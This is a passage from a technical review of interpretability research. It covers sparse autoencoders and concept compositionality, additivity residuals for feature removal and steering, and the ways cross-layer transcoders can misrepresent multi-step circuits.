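| FISTA | 0.15–0.4 | 0.75–0.95 | At least 0.95 |

Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary made little difference, even when FISTA started from the SAE's own latents. Keeping FISTA and replacing the dictionary made a large difference. The problem must therefore be mainly in the directions the SAE had learned, because even a thorough search cannot find the right combination in a dictionary that lacks the right entries. Consistent with this, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones when there were 5,000 concepts.

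With the true dictionary, FISTA's accuracy on unseen combinations was about 97% at every size. This "oracle" result shows that the activations still contained the necessary information. The correlation is less certain because the paper reports it as 0.95 or higher in the results section but 0.83 or higher in the conclusion.

The encoder could still be a second obstacle once the directions are right, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not train an SAE-style encoder on the true dictionary. One SAE, the version that keeps a fixed number of latents, was also an exception. With 100 concepts, it learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and its recovered values correlated at 0.87 with the truth on unseen combinations. In another experiment with 100 concepts, its correlation levelled off below 0.45, so the size of the exception is unclear. Its advantage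 disappeared at 5,000 concepts. DL-FISTA also failed at that scale, and its correlation was about 0.3 by 10,000 concepts. No method in the study learned a good dictionary for that many concepts.

A sparse dictionary can represent new combinations of concepts even with a plain additive decoder. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) labelled the concepts in advance instead of leaving an SAE to discover them. They used about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, gave each concept its own block of ten numbers, and trained a linear decoder to reproduce the generator's encoding of each prompt. They then swapped dark hair for blond in settings where the training prompts had never included a blond, blue-eyed character. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly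 in all of them. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other details.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their method on real language models, using eight text classification tasks.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

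DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks for Gemma, but its lead over the raw activations was under 0.2 points on average for both models. None of the tasks withheld combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for natural text does so. These results show that the method is practical for dictionaries of 16,384 latents, but not whether SAEs for real models fail on new combinations.

### A million concepts in 4,096 dimensions

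Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from SAE encoders. Take a million concepts with 100 active at a time. A nonlinear search such as FISTA needs roughly

100 × ln(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 920 dimensions

to recover them. A linear readout, which estimates each concept with one fixed direction, needs roughly

(100² / ln 100) × ln(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 20,000.

A typical language model has about 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but far too few for the linear readout. A model could therefore store every concept as a direction even though no linear probe could read them all reliably. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call these two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. The figure of 20,000 comes from their lower bound.

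Both figures leave out unknown constant factors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, the factor for the nonlinear search was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840 and still fit within 4,096 dimensions. The linear figure is also a worst case, since it guarantees success for every possible set of 100 concepts. Vompa shows that for any one set, with randomly chosen directions, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of active concepts rather than roughly to its square. But in this example, Vompa's formula still gives about 15,000 dimensions for the readout to separate present from absent concepts 99% of the time, with all active concepts at full strength. The formula is somewhat conservative, but 4,096 dimensions would probably still be too few.

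An SAE's encoder takes linear readings and then applies a threshold, so it shares much of this limitation. The theory thus points to the encoder as the source of the problem, whereas the controlled experiments pointed to the dictionary. Both could be right, because an encoder that reads concepts badly during training also provides a poor signal for learning the dictionary.

### Two faults with the same symptom

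An SAE can fail on a new combination because it has not separated the parts, even when there is no relation to miss. This happened in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests. Every activation was a sum of separate contributions, and the correct answer depended on a single concept, so a perfect list of parts would have been enough to pass every test.

Suppose "dog", "beach" and "snow" have perpendicular directions d, b and s of length 1, and an SAE has learned one latent for d + b and another for b + s. It reconstructs both training pairs perfectly. A dog in snow has the activation d + s. The SAE's closest possible reconstruction uses both latents at a third of their usual strength. This reconstruction captures only a third of the activation's squared length and wrongly includes b, the beach direction.

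Now suppose the SAE has learned d, b and s correctly but lacks a further direction w that the network uses only for dogs in snow. It again reconstructs the training pairs perfectly and leaves an error on the new pair, but this time the error is a missing relation.

The interaction contrast between "dog" and "snow" on the raw activations distinguishes the two faults, which need different remedies. More varied training data or a better learning method could separate "dog" from "beach", but even a dictionary with perfectly separated parts would need an additional entry for w.

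The opposite confusion is also possible. The latent for d + b looks like a conjunction feature for dogs on beaches, but it exists only because every dog in the training data was on a beach.

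## Testing whether feature effects add up

An SAE's decoder only adds features together, but the layers that process its output are nonlinear, so the features can still interact in their effect on the model's answer. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala measured how strongly the features interact.

### Removing random subsets of features

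The experiment starts with one prompt and one activation vector x, taken from a chosen layer and token. Ma and colleagues find the 16 latents with the largest values on that vector. They keep a random subset S of the 16 and subtract the contributions of the rest:

x(S) = x − Σ zᵢ dᵢ, summed over the selected latents that are not in S

Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the weaker latents and the reconstruction error. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and a single number, g(S), measures its response. For subject-verb agreement, g(S) is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

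For each prompt, they sample 384 of the 65,536 subsets of the sixteen latents. They use 256 to fit two models of the response and the other 128 to test the fits. The first-order model predicts the response for a subset S as a constant plus the sum of the effects of the latents in S. The pairwise model also has a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents, which applies only when S contains both.

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of variation in the response that the best model of a given kind leaves unexplained:

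SAR = (average squared error of the best fit) / (variance of g(S))

If the first-order SAR is 0.05, separate effects explain 95% of the variation across random subsets.

### SAR for two features

With two features and four equally likely subsets, SAR can be worked out by hand.

| Features kept | Sum, 2A + 3B | AND | Best additive fit to AND | XOR | Best additive fit to XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
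| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

An additive model fits the sum exactly, so the sum's first-order SAR is 0. For AND, the best additive model is off by 0.25 on every input. Its average squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so SAR is 1/3. For XOR, no additive model does better than predicting 0.5 every time. The error then equals the variance, so SAR is 1.

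For any two features under this sampling, SAR equals the squared interaction contrast divided by 16 times the variance. Squaring removes the contrast's sign, so OR, with the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 and a contrast of −1, has the same SAR as AND. SAR therefore cannot show whether an effect requires both features or either one is enough.

### Residuals across behaviours and layers

The main experiments tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a repeated name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, making a greater-than comparison, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.

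At one fairly late layer in each model, the median first-order SAR ranged from 0.015 for IOI in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so separate effects explained about 92% to 98.5% of the variation. Ma and colleagues found a positive median in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they measured, which included other layers and four smaller models. This means little without a control, because a ratio of squared errors cannot be negative. As a control, they replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout. The residual fell below 10⁻¹², which indicates that the interactions come from the model's later layers and not from the fitting method.

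SAR was usually much higher in earlier layers. The table gives the medians at the earliest and latest layers they sampled.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.200 → 0.256 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.282 → 0.092 |
| IOI | 0.226 → 0.073 | 0.127 → 0.015 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

A simple explanation for the decline in eight of the nine cases is that an edit near the end of the network passes through fewer nonlinear layers, so it has fewer chances to interact with other edits. Consistent with this, SAR also fell in eight of the nine cases when the researchers used random axes instead of the SAE's features. A low residual in a late layer is therefore only weak evidence about the SAE's quality.

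### Learned features and rotated axes

The random axes come from rotating the 16 contributions within the space they span, while keeping their total the same. With three contributions δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, one such rotation gives

- −⅓δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- ⅔δ₁ − ⅓δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- ⅔δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ − ⅓δ₃

These pieces still sum to δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃, but each mixes all three features. Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of the rotated pieces and compared the resulting SAR with that of the original features.

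The SAE's features had a lower median SAR than the rotated axes in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the rotated axes. For the greater-than comparison in the same model, they were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656. These figures come from the first 100 prompts in a fixed order, and those prompts may not be typical. On pronouns in Mistral, for example, the features' median was 0.024 on those prompts and 0.049 on the full set of 1,000.

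In the control, random subsets of the rotated pieces produce activations with the same mean and covariance as random subsets of the features, so larger edits cannot explain the difference. More likely, later layers respond to the learned features somewhat separately.

Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount of the first feature, or zero if that amount is negative. Keeping or removing whole features sets the amount to 1 or 0, and the neuron's output is additive. With the rotated pieces above, the amount is −⅓ if only the first piece is kept, ⅔ if only the second is kept, and ⅓ if both are. The neuron outputs 0, ⅔ and ⅓, so the contrast is ⅓ − 0 − ⅔ + 0 = −⅓. This interaction comes from dividing the input differently, since the neuron is the same in both cases.

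The example also shows a weakness in the control. Latents in most SAEs cannot be negative, so an activation with −⅓ of a feature may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Such unnatural inputs could cause some of the higher SAR for rotated axes. SAEs with random decoder directions, like those Korznikov and colleagues tested, would be a useful second control because their latents can also be kept non-negative.

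### What pairs add

The exact response often matters less than which combination of features has the largest effect. Ma and colleagues therefore measured rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out subsets. Adding pairs raised this correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. If someone used the predictions to pick the subset with the highest response, adding pairs would reduce the average shortfall from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range between the best and worst subsets.

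In a control, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairwise model predicted the order better than the control in all 18 comparisons, so more coefficients alone do not explain the improvement. Pairs accounted for 87% of the first-order residual for agreement in Mistral but only 28% for the greater-than comparison in Gemma.

Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to whether effects would add. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, a higher SAR went with more errors in predicting whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the response, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 depending on the behaviour. Reconstruction error had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with the same mistakes. The correlation with SAR is partly a result of calculating both measures from the same responses. The weak correlation with reconstruction error is also unsurprising,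 because the experiment holds the reconstruction error constant. Even so, choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction won't necessarily give features whose effects can be added.

### Steering with several features

Interactions between features were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model than when they removed active ones. They took 16 features that other researchers had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They tried 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 questions, then fitted their statistical models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

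| Model of the response | SAR | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The effect of adding pairs varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell in four subjects, including law, where it dropped from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise. The overall residual is also uncertain, because a smaller sample of combinations gave 0.78 for the first-order model with the same 16 features.

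Two aspects of the design also make interactions more likely. First, the 16 features belong to 16 different layers, so adding one in an early layer changes the activations to which later features are added. Second, the response variable is accuracy, which changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit. Suppose the correct answer trails by 1 logit and each of two features raises its logit by 0.6. Adding either feature alone leaves the answer wrong, but adding both makes it correct. Accuracy on that question is therefore an AND of the two features, even though their effects on the logit are additive.

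*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also found that steering vectors work less well in combination. Applying two at once reduced the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested, and many of the outputs were somewhat incoherent. The reduction could occur even if the vectors don't interact. For example, a formality vector that always makes text less humorous by a fixed amount would offset some of a humour vector's effect. Measuring how each vector affects the other's trait when applied alone would show whether such fixed effects explain the reduction.

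### What a small residual can hide

SAR is a share of the total variation, so it can be small despite an interaction if the features' separate effects are strong. If 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the response and the other two together add 1 through an exact XOR, the total variance is 14 × ¼ + ¼ = 3.75. The XOR accounts for ¼ of a unit of that variance, so the first-order SAR is 0.067. With an AND instead of the XOR, it is 0.017. Both values lie within the range that Ma and colleagues measured at their main layers, so residuals as small as theirs are compatible with an exact logical operation on two of the features.

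A conjunction feature can hide an interaction completely. If a single latent for "blue square" raises the model's answer by a fixed amount, removing it always has the same effect and SAR is 0. If the dictionary instead has separate latents for "blue" and "square" that a later layer combines, the same behaviour gives a SAR of 1/3. The advantage of SAE features over rotated axes could therefore come partly from features that already represent combinations.

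The experiment also edits only one token at one layer, so it cannot measure an interaction between a feature on "dog" and a feature on "man". Much of what distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" may depend on such interactions. The experiment cannot detect a relation that exists only in the reconstruction error either, because the error is present in every run.

The results also depend on the number and choice of features. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of selected features from 6 to 20 raised the median SAR from 0.046 to 0.087 for the greater-than comparison and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. The selected features are the most active ones, and these may be unusual. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features with the largest shares of total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than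 others.

Some of the six behaviours depend on relations. IOI, for instance, requires the model to notice which name occurs twice. But the researchers did not compare matched prompts that differ only in how their parts are arranged. A more direct test would use such prompts and remove features from several tokens, at a layer before the model has worked out the relation.

### Large interactions between attention heads

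IOI shows how much it matters where effects are measured. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied the same task in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the IOI circuit. The new study disabled heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without a repeated name, then measured how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell.

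| Heads disabled | Fall in the correct name's lead, in logits |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, disabling all the heads would lower the lead by 6.19 logits. The actual drop is about 2.5 logits smaller, an interaction of about −2.5 between the two groups. Disabling the other heads lowers the lead when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 logits when the circuit is disabled. No order-preserving rescaling of the output could remove this reversal.

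The result is compatible with the SAR of 0.015 for IOI in Mistral. The heads cover the whole network, including the layers that find the repeated name, whereas the SAR measurement starts at layer 24 of 32. By then, the model has probably done most of the computation that finds the name, and features that represent the output of that computation can have nearly additive effects. The two studies used different models, so confirming this explanation would require measuring both quantities in one model.

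### When one-at-a-time tests mislead

Researchers often rank components by disabling each one separately. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail in the IOI circuit. Some heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads can take over when the main ones stop working. In one-at-a-time tests, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. Holding later heads at their original values, so that they could not compensate, changed the scores to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main heads.

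The first-order model behind SAR is less vulnerable to this problem because it averages over many random subsets. Suppose the response is an OR of two features, both present. Removing either one changes nothing, so adding the two single effects wrongly predicts that removing both changes nothing. A first-order model fitted to all four subsets gives each feature an effect of ½. So even when SAR is low, adding up effects from one-at-a-time removals may give the wrong answer.

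Ignoring interactions may make little difference when the goal is only to find important heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues scored rankings of heads on how well they identified those whose loss disables the task. Across 15 combinations of model and task, their interaction-aware method averaged 0.65 with its default settings, and the best one-at-a-time ranking averaged 0.64.

### Removing two or three features together

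In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed SAE features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect of removing two features was about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 59%. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger.

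Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no logic gates that need several of them at once. But an AND gate would produce the same pattern. If a response needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it and removing both does no further damage, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. For an AND of three features, it is a third of the sum. Fully redundant features, where either is enough, would show no effect from single removals and a large effect from removing both. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that corrupting a model's components can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates.

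The results do not establish that Geneformer contains AND gates either. Later features cannot fall below zero, so if the first removal has already switched a feature off, a second has little left to reduce. The sample was also narrow. It had eight groups of three features, and in seven of them all three features came from the same biological pathway.

### Small and large edits

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth model, the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is bounded by the product of how far the edit moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how sharply the later computation curves. Interactions can therefore look negligible when the prompts are nearly identical.

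The same reasoning applies to features. If the response of later layers curves gently, halving every removal should roughly halve the separate effects and quarter the interaction contrasts. SAR depends on the squares of these quantities, so it should fall to about a quarter. When Ma and colleagues halved the removals, SAR fell in eight of nine cases. Their main results describe fairly large edits, which on average remove half of the strongest features. The effects of smaller edits should be closer to additive.

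Some interactions change far more abruptly. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examines pairs of rows in the MLP weights of DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. For one pair, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 2.01 when both rows were removed completely, but by only 0.05 when they were partially suppressed at a strength of 0.5. If that setting halves the rows' outputs, an interaction caused by gentle curvature would shrink fourfold. This one shrank 38-fold, which is more like crossing a threshold, so a test that used only small edits would have missed it almost entirely.

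The choice of component and output can even reverse the trend across layers. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) removed random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. They separated individual from joint effects using similar mathematics to SAR, but found that interactions made up a larger share of the effect in later layers. Heads may interact differently from features, and accuracy has the same threshold as in the steering experiment. Repeating the head removals with logits as the output would show how much of the increase comes from that threshold.

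## A two-step logic circuit that a transcoder flattens

Researchers can rarely mark an explanation of a language model right or wrong, because nobody knows the model's true computation. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the researchers avoid this problem by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

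where each input is 1 for true and −1 for false. No sum of separate contributions can produce this. Changing a affects the answer only if c and d differ, and the direction of the effect then depends on b.

### Five neurons in two layers

The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 only when a is true and b is false, and f is 1 only in the reverse case, so e + f gives a XOR b. Likewise, g + h gives c XOR d. The second layer has a single neuron, which computes the AND:

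i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| Inputs a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In the first row, both XORs are true. In the second, c and d match, so only one XOR is true and the sum does not exceed the threshold. Each of the nine values, a to i, has its own direction in the network's activations, so an experimenter can erase any one without disturbing the others.

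### Eight features and no second step

The researchers trained two kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. A per-layer transcoder imitates each layer separately, whereas a cross-layer transcoder's prediction for the output of layer ℓ also includes what features in earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here z(k) holds the values of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ.

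Both transcoders reconstructed the network perfectly. But under enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching outputs.

A simplified version shows how one layer can do this. The feature ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 for the inputs in the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Four such features, one for each combination that makes i true, add up to i. They form a lookup table, and none of them computes "a XOR b" for a later step to use.

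This explanation predicts every output correctly but misdescribes how the network computes it. Suppose we erase e after the first layer has run on the inputs 1, −1, −1, 1. In the real network, i falls to 0 because h alone can't overcome the threshold. But the cross-layer transcoder's first-layer features have already written 1 to i, so it predicts no change. The researchers confirmed that breaking the link between the layers makes the real network fail.

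The per-layer transcoder recovered both steps. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and they activated only when the expression was true. The transcoder did not build a lookup table from a, b, c and d, although it could have, since residual connections also carry them to the second layer.

The network's small size makes the shortcut unusually easy. Each layer of the transcoder had 32 features, twice the number of possible inputs. An AND of ten XORs would need 21 neurons in the hand-built design, while a table of its true combinations would have 1,024 entries. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, so a transcoder might have to keep the intermediate steps.

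### What an extra decoder costs

Features that span several layers can make a computation shorter to describe. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes two features that persist through five layers and combine along the way, through an AND, into a third. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need 13 entries to represent this, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would need three. The paper also warns that the resulting causal description probably differs from the causal structure of the model itself.

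The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used makes such features cheap. For each feature, it is proportional to

tanh(c‖W‖z)

where z is the feature's value, c is a constant, and W joins all the feature's decoder vectors into one long vector. The length of W grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. With decoder vectors of length 1, it is 1 for one layer, about 1.41 for two and 3 for nine. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature already pays nearly the maximum.

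Suppose cz is 2 and the decoder vectors have length 1. The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing the length of W with the sum of the separate decoder lengths, a change the researchers proposed as a way to remove the discount.

| Solution | Joined decoders | Summed decoder lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, writing to one layer | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| One feature, writing to two layers | 0.993 | 0.999 |
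| Two features, writing to one layer each | 1.928 | 1.928 |

The original penalty adds 0.029 for reaching the second layer through an extra decoder and 0.964 for reaching it through an extra feature. Summing the decoder lengths barely changes these amounts, because tanh has already levelled off. This may explain why Hansen saw little difference in how activity was spread across layers when trying summed lengths on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately would give both solutions a penalty of 1.928. Transcoders that keep only the k largest features don't penalize extra decoders.

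The logic network itself is weaker evidence about the penalty. A transcoder that copied the five neurons would have 1.25 active features on average, while the trained one had about two. The penalty also depends on the size of the decoders, so counting active features does not settle which solution has the lower penalty. The experiment gives stronger evidence that training can end in a shortcut than it does about the cause.

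### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should have disproportionately many active features in early layers. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, the number was similar across layers.

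They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had trained, and added up how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. The total rose steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder.

However, a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also be weighted towards early layers, because it credits a persistent feature only once. If a feature appears in the first layer and persists to the tenth, the transcoder credits it to the first. The researchers accept that a persistent feature and a shortcut can look identical in these measurements.

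Ameisen and colleagues had already encountered this ambiguity. In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path length from prompt to output was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Some of the reduction was harmless, because the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it happens in the model, that graph omits a real part of the computation.

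Their interventions suggest that the graphs are accurate over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects on the whole activation vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, where skipped steps would cause the most error.

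Concentration in the earliest layers is not universal either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports that each layer's reconstruction in two vision transformers depended most on features from nearby layers. The paper measures contributions to intermediate activations rather than to the final output, so its result does not directly contradict the one for Gemma.

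### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The researchers used the two kinds of transcoder to study how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", and got a different explanation from each.

The per-layer graph contained two important groups of features. One promoted forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, such as "build" and "move". Together they singled out "sell". On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a little memorised information about the licence.

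The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Its "sell" features drew mainly on features in the first two layers that identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. The graph suggested that the model had memorised the text and was looking up the next word.

The researchers checked that the verb features were not specific to the licence. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These tests show that the features have a general grammatical effect, but not how much the model relies on it when reciting the real licence, where token-level memory might have been enough.

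The correct circuit is also unknown. The researchers say that Gemma may use a shallow lookup, in which case the cross-layer graph would be right and the intermediate step would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. A commenter raised the possibility that the cross-layer dictionary is just missing a feature, for reasons unrelated to its ability to skip layers. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic and that more case studies were under way.

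### Whether the right answers are enough

Another commenter wanted the logic example to include inputs on which the transcoder gives wrong answers. The commenter thought that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and that values other than 1 and −1 should reveal such errors.

The simplified lookup table fails in this way. For the inputs 2, −1, 1, 1, the real network gives e = 2 and the other first-layer neurons 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1, but all four entries in the table give 0. The trained transcoder has different weights, so its errors may occur on other inputs.

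Lange agreed that the test would be interesting, and mentioned an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct answers on new inputs. Two models might multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, although their internal steps differ.

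A related objection was that a single layer can compute the whole expression, so a one-layer description might be acceptable. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task.

Erasing e is a useful test because it does not require unfamiliar inputs. The lookup table gets the effect wrong even on inputs from its training data, which matters to anyone who wants to edit a model and needs to know what happens when an intermediate result changes. Ordinary outputs alone are consistent with too many explanations. *Paper Digest* (2026) summarises a study that enumerated every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. The study found that several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that some circuits had several valid interpretations.

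### A false conjunction within one layer

Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a single layer that returns the absolute value of each input coordinate separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced about 5% of the data with one repeated vector, p, whose first three coordinates were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detected p as a whole and produced all three outputs. The features for the individual coordinates shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

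In the logic network, the transcoder hid a step that combined the parts. Here it made the opposite mistake and represented a combination that the layer never computes, since each output depends on only one input. The sparsity penalty favours this mistake, as it favours spurious conjunctions in SAEs. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

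To fix this, Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians of the real layer and the transcoder, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the real layer's first output responds only to the first input, while the transcoder's, with the memorised feature, responds to all three. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

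A similar penalty might expose the skipped step in the logic network. When the expression is true, the second layer's output rises by 1 for each unit added to e, whereas the output of a transcoder with no active second-layer features does not change. Olah tested only one layer and described two difficulties. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. And if neurons are in superposition, the real Jacobian contains interference that a good explanation should leave out.

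Limiting how far a feature can write would address skipping more directly. In an 80-layer model, allowing each feature to reach only five layers would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training. It would not prevent a shortcut between adjacent layers, which is enough to flatten the logic network. When Lindsey and colleagues limited the range of a related kind of dictionary, its performance changed gradually with the range, so no range stood out as the best compromise.

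*fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared by several layers, one or two layers effectively determine each latent's activation, even though its decoder reaches many layers. These latents tend to detect surface patterns such as digits. The paper proposes restricting and sharing the cross-layer weights.

### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders replace a network's layers with new ones that can compute the same results differently. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that instead splits the network into components that sum to its original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended this approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

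They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A separate network estimates each piece's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours explanations with few important pieces, but the output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is weakened or removed. These combinations include random ones and ones that an adversarial search chooses to do the most damage.

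This requirement is meant to rule out lookup tables, in which the decomposition has one component for each training example and that component alone can reproduce the network's output on its example. Such a decomposition would look perfect if the other components were always switched off. But the method also tests it with some of the others left on, and their contributions would spoil the output.

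The same requirement should make the XOR shortcut difficult. The hand-built first layer has no weights that write to i. A component that wrote to i would need other components to cancel it, and removing those would expose the false connection. This is a prediction, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not test the logic network.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that their language model used about 10,000 weight pieces, of which each token needed 205 on average. When they gave the method between half and four times its usual capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. With each method's standard training, the weight pieces preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched.

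The decomposition is still far from exact. With unimportant pieces randomly weakened, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. The adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that made the output diverge from the original predictions by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320.

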